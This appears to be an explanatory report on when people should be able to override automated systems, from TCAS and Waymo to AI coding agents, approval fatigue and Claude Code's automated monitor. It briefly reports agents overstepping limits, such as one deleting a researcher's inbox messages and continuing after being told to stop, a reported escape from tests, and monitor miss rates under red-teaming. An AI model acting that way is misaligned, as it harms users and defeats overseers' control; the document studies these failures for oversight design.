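On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working two positions alone, and maintenance had disabled part of the radar's collision warning and the main telephone lines. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Russian co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the controller repeated his instruction and the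 crew kept descending, while the Boeing crew followed TCAS and descended too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, most of them children.

The controller's order would have been reasonable if TCAS hadn't existed. But the controller's screen did not show TCAS commands, so the controller overruled one without knowing it had been issued. The order also contradicted half of a coordinated plan while the other half went ahead. This is a further argument against a power to overrule every decision, because when machines coordinate, a person who changes one decision can make another, previously correct decision deadly.

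The German investigators' 2004 report put much of the blame on organisations. The Swiss air traffic company had tolerated one controller working alone at night, and international rules and the Tupolev's manuals were unclear about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. Seventeen months before the collision, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order instead of the conflicting TCAS instruction.

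EU law now requires pilots to follow a TCAS command immediately, even if it conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. Once a crew reports that it is following a TCAS command, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Controllers can therefore no longer overrule TCAS, but pilots still can in emergencies it can't detect, such as a loss of engine power that makes a climb impossible.

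### Airbus, Boeing and the limits of flight

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether a pilot may fly an aircraft beyond its normal limits. In normal operation, the computers in a modern Airbus won't bank it more than 67 degrees or raise its nose so far that it stalls, however far the pilot moves the stick. On Boeing's 777 and 787, the control wheel becomes harder to turn past about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

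Airbus pilots can pull back fully on the stick to avoid a mountain without worrying about a stall. Boeing pilots can exceed a limit in situations the designers did not foresee. Both policies depend on the aircraft's sensors. In October 2008, false readings made a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch sharply downwards over the Indian Ocean, and the aircraft at first did not respond when the captain tried to raise the nose. More than 100 people were injured. In November 2014, frozen sensors made a Lufthansa A321 lose about 4,000 feet after take-off from Bilbao. The crew regained full control by switching off some of the computers supplying the false data, which disabled the aircraft's protections. Europe's aviation regulator then told all crews of similar aircraft how to do this.

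So even if pilots can't override a limit in normal operation, there must be a way to disable it when its sensors fail. Boeing's policy doesn't guarantee this either, as the two 737 MAX crashes showed. Both manufacturers have built very safe fleets, and accident statistics don't show that either policy is better.

The same regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), classifies AI partly by who has final authority. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with one, and level 3 AI makes and carries out decisions by itself. A person can still override AI at level 3A, but nobody can at level 3B. EASA therefore accepts in principle that aircraft could use some AI that nobody can override. However, its first proposal for turning its AI guidance into rules, published in November 2025, covers only levels 1 and 2, where people keep more authority.

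### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 152 lets drivers of cars and vans interrupt emergency braking, much as the rule for trucks and buses does. Its examples of actions that show the driver is aware of the emergency include pressing the accelerator to the floor and using the indicator. A surprised driver can rarely cancel needless braking in time to matter, but there are good reasons to give car drivers more power than train drivers. A train's computer is given the point where the train must stop, whereas a car's computer has to infer from cameras or radar that an obstacle is real. A car driver can also steer around the obstacle.

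UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers and controls its speed on roads such as motorways while the driver does something else. The driver can take over by turning the wheel with more force than a threshold set to prevent accidental takeovers. But the car may weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. When the car signals the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. Most drivers can take the wheel within that time, though they may need longer to steer steadily again.

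Driverless cars need different rules because there may be nobody in them who can drive. Under a 2021 German law, a remote "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off and to approve a manoeuvre the car proposes. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe state instead.

Newer rules concentrate on the manufacturer and the fleet. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed a draft global regulation under which manufacturers must make a documented case that their system is safe, and monitor it in use. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024 with duties starting in July 2026, lets emergency services tell a company electronically to keep its cars out of an area. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, and the cars must have a device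 that lets firefighters or police talk to a remote human. People can therefore change where the cars may go while the system is running, without anyone having to approve turns or lane changes.

### Waymo: no human veto on each manoeuvre

Waymo carries passengers in several US cities in cars with no driver. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), remote staff answer questions that a car sends them, and the car can use or reject their advice. They do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars drove over four million miles a week, or at least 340 miles for each hour a staff member was on duty. Having a person watch each car would require more than 40 times as many staff, and the Tempe crash showed that even someone sitting in the car may not be paying attention.

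Some US staff can also prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February that staff had never done this outside training.

#### When the human gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a query to a remote agent: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

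In this case the Waymo car behaved correctly until a person intervened. Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning. Waymo's software was a weak point too. Austin's school district had reported several other Waymo cars passing stopped buses, and Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles. All seven assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the car in Austin did not. All seven also refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much of a car's safety comes from its software and how much from those staff.

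Remote staff can't do much in an emergency. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB mentions no action by a remote agent until after the collision, when one called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

#### The crash record

The safety engineer Phil Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination. Crash statistics roughly measure this combined safety, since they reflect how the cars performed with whatever help they received.

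Waymo compared its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The company had raised that benchmark to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95 per cent.

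The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by US car insurers, independently reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes that people would report to the police than human drivers did in four cities. They had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers on a small sample. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt.

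These strong results show that a car can be safer than human drivers on city streets even when nobody can veto each manoeuvre. Nobody has compared these cars with and without a human driver who has a veto, so the results don't show that adding such a driver would make them less safe.

#### The freeway ban

The comparison excludes freeways because the human benchmark does. Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026 it paused them in several cities while it changed its software, citing problems in construction zones, as FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. It began gradually restoring them in late July.

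On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It says that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The ban lasts until the company can show that its cars safely detect and respond to hazards such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

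The episode shows a weakness in oversight that starts only when the machine signals for help. If a car classifies a closed lane as open, nothing prompts it to send that signal. Published accounts don't establish whether remote staff had any chance to stop the three cars, but a human driver would probably have noticed the closure. The regulator's intervention was also late in one sense, because the changes made after May had not solved the problem.

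The regulator still exercised real oversight, and did so before anyone was injured. It withdrew permission for freeways but left the cars running on city streets, where the evidence for them is much better. Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. This restored a human veto over the one function that had proved unreliable, without putting a driver back in every car.

### An override is also a hazard

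*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats human oversight as one layer of a larger safety architecture, because people can't address every risk. An engineer who adds an override has to ask how it could cause harm, as with any other part of the architecture. One way to do this comes from STPA, a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. The engineer considers four ways in which each command a controller can give could be dangerous. The table applies this to remote staff who tell a stopped driverless car to proceed.

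| What goes wrong with the command | Possible result |
|---|---|
| It comes when it shouldn't | The car passes a school bus that is loading children |
| It doesn't come when it should | The car goes on blocking an ambulance |
| It comes too late | The road was clear when the agent looked but isn't any more |
| It applies for too long | The car keeps using the oncoming lane after passing the obstruction |

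Each line suggests a different safeguard. To deal with late commands, for example, an engineer can limit the speed at which the car will accept them. Suppose a camera picture takes a quarter of a second to reach the agent and the reply takes just as long. In that half-second, a car moving at 2 mph travels about 45 centimetres and one moving at 10 mph travels 2.2 metres, not counting the agent's thinking time. Waymo's limit for its staff is 2 mph. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

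Nuclear engineers use a stricter safeguard that gives the safety system priority over everything else. An IAEA guide recommends "priority logic", so that wrong data from a less important system can't prevent a safety function from working. It also recommends sending data from the safety system to less important ones over links that physically can't carry anything back, so that a fault in the ordinary control computer can't block a shutdown.

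AI can replace that ordinary control computer. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, covers the use of non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment. Suppose an AI system steers a warehouse vehicle at up to 1.5 metres per second, and a separate laser scanner cuts the power and applies the brakes when it detects anything too close. If the scanner and brakes take half a second to respond, and the vehicle then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, at full speed it travels 0.75 metres before braking and another 0.75 metres while braking. The scanner must therefore react to anything within 1.5 metres, plus a margin. The AI can choose any route, and engineers can show that the vehicle will stop for a person standing in its way without proving that the AI chooses well.

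The benefit depends on the scanner being independent of the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the scanner fails to stop the vehicle once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in ten million hours. But if something such as thick dust blinds both systems in 1 per cent of the dangerous cases, one gets through about every 99,000 hours, roughly a hundred times as often. A supervisor who caught 70 per cent of dangerous commands in time would let one through about every 3,300 hours, which is still about 30 times as often as the scanner would with this shared failure.

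### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reactor shutdown systems and automatic train brakes deserve protection from human override because they are simple and engineers have verified them. They compare a few measurements with fixed limits, so engineers can examine the rule and test it around each limit. A system that has learned from data to recognise a construction closure has no such rule to examine. Its input is a stream of images that never repeats exactly, and engineers can't list all the ways it could go wrong.

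Nuclear regulators are wary even of conventional software. According to the IAEA guide, failures from software errors are hard to predict, and fail-safe design doesn't work well against design faults. Equipment can be built to shut down safely when it loses power, but that doesn't help if it computes the wrong answer while powered. The guide recommends disciplined development and, where engineers can't demonstrate enough reliability, a second system of a different kind.

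Experience can partly replace inspection, but it accumulates slowly for rare events. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill no more often than human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles are plenty for comparing injuries but only about enough for a first comparison of deaths. The software also kept changing over those miles, whereas a train's braking rule can stay the same for decades. The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, whom Sataua interviewed, thinks the changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current version.

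A simple safety function can't always take over the difficult part. A laser scanner can detect an object in a vehicle's path, but no equally simple sensor can detect that a road is closed. If highway authorities published every closure electronically, a conventional program could keep cars off closed roads, though it would miss closures that nobody had entered. A safety function also needs a safe state to put the machine in. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse, less so in the fast lane of a freeway, and impossible in the air.

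Even simple functions have needed correction. After Überlingen, engineers improved how TCAS reverses its commands when one aircraft flies opposite to its command, and the EU made the new version compulsory from December 2015. The Lufthansa crew near Bilbao needed a way to switch off protections that had worked well for years. Learned systems are likely to need correction more often, so people should keep the authority to stop or restrict them. The only functions operators should be unable to override are safety functions that engineers can verify.

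When a learned system may refuse a human's command, as Waymo's cars can and German law requires, the refusal is easiest to justify if it leaves the machine in a safe state. Wrongly refusing to move past a school bus causes a delay, but wrongly refusing an order to stop could kill someone. The lane-keeping rule is harder to defend on this ground because a car that ignores its driver's steering keeps moving. Its manufacturer should have to show that the car is right about imminent collisions far more often than the driver.

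## What changes when the system is an AI agent taking thousands of actions?

An AI agent can take thousands of actions on a single instruction, and people who have to approve each one mostly click "yes". In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, paid testers approved about six in seven dangerous commands. People can still oversee an agent, but they need to judge fewer decisions, and other controls have to handle the rest.

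### What counts as one decision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A loan program gives one answer per application, but an agent given a goal takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or gets stuck.

Decisions are hard to count when an agent takes thousands of actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, worked out a pattern that matched the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent's work could count as one decision, three, or one for each branch. Someone who approved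 the first two steps would have seen nothing wrong.

The number of actions also affects the person's role. In Baum and Laux's terms, a user who must approve the agent's plan is a gate for the plan, but at most a switch for the steps that follow.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. An agent may have good reason to read a customer list and good reason to post on a public website, but if it does both, it may publish the list.

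### How products ask for permission

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Four asked the user to approve actions at least sometimes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval every time an action needed a permission, and users could not give it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser, so it could open a user's Gmail without asking.

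Some settings gave less control than they appeared to. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", the software sometimes approved actions itself without telling the user, such as creating an email draft. Users could prevent this only by disabling the tool entirely.

Approval prompts are often uninformative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents handling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had let the agent approve everything automatically, since they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine,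 but approving it allows every command in the script.

### What people do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all the prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

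In a test run by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced the command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Engineers on a live system might do better, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose, but that doesn't explain why refusals became less common as the session went on.

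Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but people evidently engage more with plans than with single actions.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how long people take to review an agent's actions. The 113 participants, none of them from the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action spent a total of 142 seconds, about eight per action, and blocked 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. Some unrequested actions were reasonable to approve, such as a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most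 participants allowed and many travellers would welcome.

People also change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and argues that laws should not require approval of every action. The figures suggest that experienced users are watching at least some of the time. They don't show whether users interrupt when it matters for safety, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

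Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found a similar mixture. The practitioners set limits beforehand, follow the work as it happens or review it afterwards. How closely they check depends on the risk, their trust in the agent and how rushed they are.

Since August, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have defaulted to an automated check instead of prompts. In late October, Anthropic began extending this to most of its Claude apps.

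### Does the work wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People using an agent have to supervise it while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces more than they can read, so they take shortcuts, such as assuming that it will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also get out of practice, like Bainbridge's operators.

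They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat people's approval as a sign of success when training or evaluating agents. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may produce more such summaries, making careful review even harder.

The evidence is strongest for fatigue within a session, where results from Anthropic's testers fit the argument well. For a lasting loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on research into older automation, programmers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. This evidence is a good reason to measure overseers' skills over time, but it doesn't yet show that supervising agents for a year makes an engineer worse at it.

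They consider the objection that people will adapt, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and to present a finished piece of work as one batch with the changes marked. They say employers should provide breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and avoid appointing overseers who benefit from approving the output. They also propose planting known errors and giving anyone who misses them a break or retraining. Monitoring how long people spend on each review could also reveal fading attention, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data against staff.

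### Article 14 and agents

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) of the AI Act naively assumes that overseers can understand what a system is doing in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. Agents may act far faster than people and pass work to other agents. An automatic kill switch works only if its designers foresee the events that should trigger it, and a rollback requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has done something irreversible.

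Their criticism is most convincing on real-time understanding. A person can press a stop button without listing the reasons in advance, though they still have to notice that something is wrong. The article's proportionality clause also leaves room for limits and monitoring instead of a chance to override each step, but it gives little indication of how much of either an agent would need.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's, because the deployer's general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly cover setting up complex oversight. Many agents fall outside Article 14 because they aren't high-risk systems. An agent that acts as a safety component in a power grid would be covered, but one that updates a hospital's servers might not be.

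### An agent maintaining a hospital's software

Suppose a hospital engineer tells an agent to install security updates on 60 servers overnight and fix whatever the updates break. The agent takes 2,000 actions. Approving them all at eight seconds each would take a person almost four and a half hours, and eight seconds is not enough to judge a change to a medical database.

One update requires the laboratory database to store the level of a drug in patients' blood in micrograms per litre instead of milligrams. The agent converts the old values and adjusts the screens that doctors use. Both changes are correct, but the pharmacy's dosing program reads the same database and still interprets the values as milligrams. It therefore calculates levels a thousand times too high and advises staff to withhold the drug.

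The table shows five ways to oversee the agent without approving every action, and how each could miss this error.

| Arrangement | What the engineer decides | How the error could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible or costly actions | Whether the agent may delete the old database | The unit change is easy to reverse, so it needs no approval |
| Limits set in advance | Which servers and accounts the agent may use | The laboratory database is within the limits |
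| Automated monitor | What the monitor blocks, and how to respond to its alerts | It treats "fix whatever breaks" as permission for the change |
| Trial run | Whether the finished work goes live | The test copy leaves out the pharmacy program |
| Undo | When to go back to the old version | Nobody notices until a patient has missed a dose |

#### Fewer approvals

Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, the engineer would have 16 irreversible actions to approve, which would take 80 minutes at five minutes each. The share could well be higher in a hospital, since Anthropic's sample covers all kinds of work.

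Reversibility alone is a poor test of whether a change needs approval. A technician could restore the old units in a minute, but a patient might already have gone without the drug. The hospital should therefore also require approval for any change that could affect treatment before anyone reverses it, including changes to data that a medical program reads.

Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as standing permission. They also want people to be able to say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, if the engineer refuses to let the agent delete a database, they should be able to specify whether it may try to empty the database instead.

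#### Limits that settle something

The hospital could restrict the agent to the 60 servers, deny it administrator accounts and bar it from changing anything the pharmacy uses. It would need to enforce these limits outside the agent. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

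Software that enforces a limit can also misclassify an action. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort agents' tools into categories such as spending or deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each category, the program failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked.

People may also put off decisions when asked to set rules in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules for four kinds of action before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving most decisions until later. They then blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, a smaller share than the people who approved everything one at a time. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133. The "never" rules, however, blocked every action they covered. Yan recruited some of this group later without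 random assignment, so the comparison between groups isn't perfect.

#### Who checks the monitor?

Claude Code's automated check is a second AI model that examines the riskier actions before they take effect. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to take over approvals.

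The monitor did much better than the testers, blocking 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It allowed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring human approval as well would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have meant prompting people for every action.

The monitor does less well on mistakes that agents make in real work. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions but missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The hospital's vague instruction to "fix whatever breaks" could lead to the same mistake.

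A second monitor could check the first, but if both rely on similar models they may miss the same things, and someone would still have to check the second. People can check a monitor without repeating its work by planting dangerous actions and reviewing a random sample of the actions it allowed. Outsiders should do some of this testing, because a company that sells a monitor has a reason to test it gently. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its monitor with invented cases. After Anthropic improved the monitor, it missed 7 per cent of these attacks, down from 12 per cent.

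The hospital's engineer must also know what the monitor is for. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That is sensible if the engineer has 16 changes to review, but Anthropic's own experiment suggests that reviewing 2,000 would achieve little.

#### Trial runs and undo

In a trial run, the agent does all its work on a copy of the hospital's systems. The engineer can then send an invented patient's blood test through the copied laboratory, ward and pharmacy systems. If the dosing program recommends withholding a drug the patient needs, the error is obvious, even though none of the agent's individual changes looked wrong.

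The copy has to include everything that reads the changed data, which is hard in a hospital with hundreds of connected programs. The copy must also be sealed off from the real systems, because agents sometimes treat a shared resource as if it were only for testing. Michael and Roesner cite a BBC report from July 2026 that Claude had escaped its tests and hacked three organisations.

Undoing a change can fix problems the trial missed, but it becomes harder with time. By Monday, the laboratory may have added 5,000 new results in micrograms. Restoring Friday's database would delete those results, and if the engineer restored only the old software, it would misread them. The engineer therefore needs a tested way to reverse the change that keeps the new results, and someone has to look for problems while that method is still easy to use.

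The hospital could make the changes live on one ward first and have a pharmacist compare the program's advice with the previous day's. A sudden run of withheld doses would show up after a few patients, and the pharmacist could correct the doses by hand while the engineer restored the old version. This error was visible only in the combined effect of the agent's 2,000 actions, which the engineer and the pharmacist would have judged even though nobody had judged 1,984 of those actions individually.
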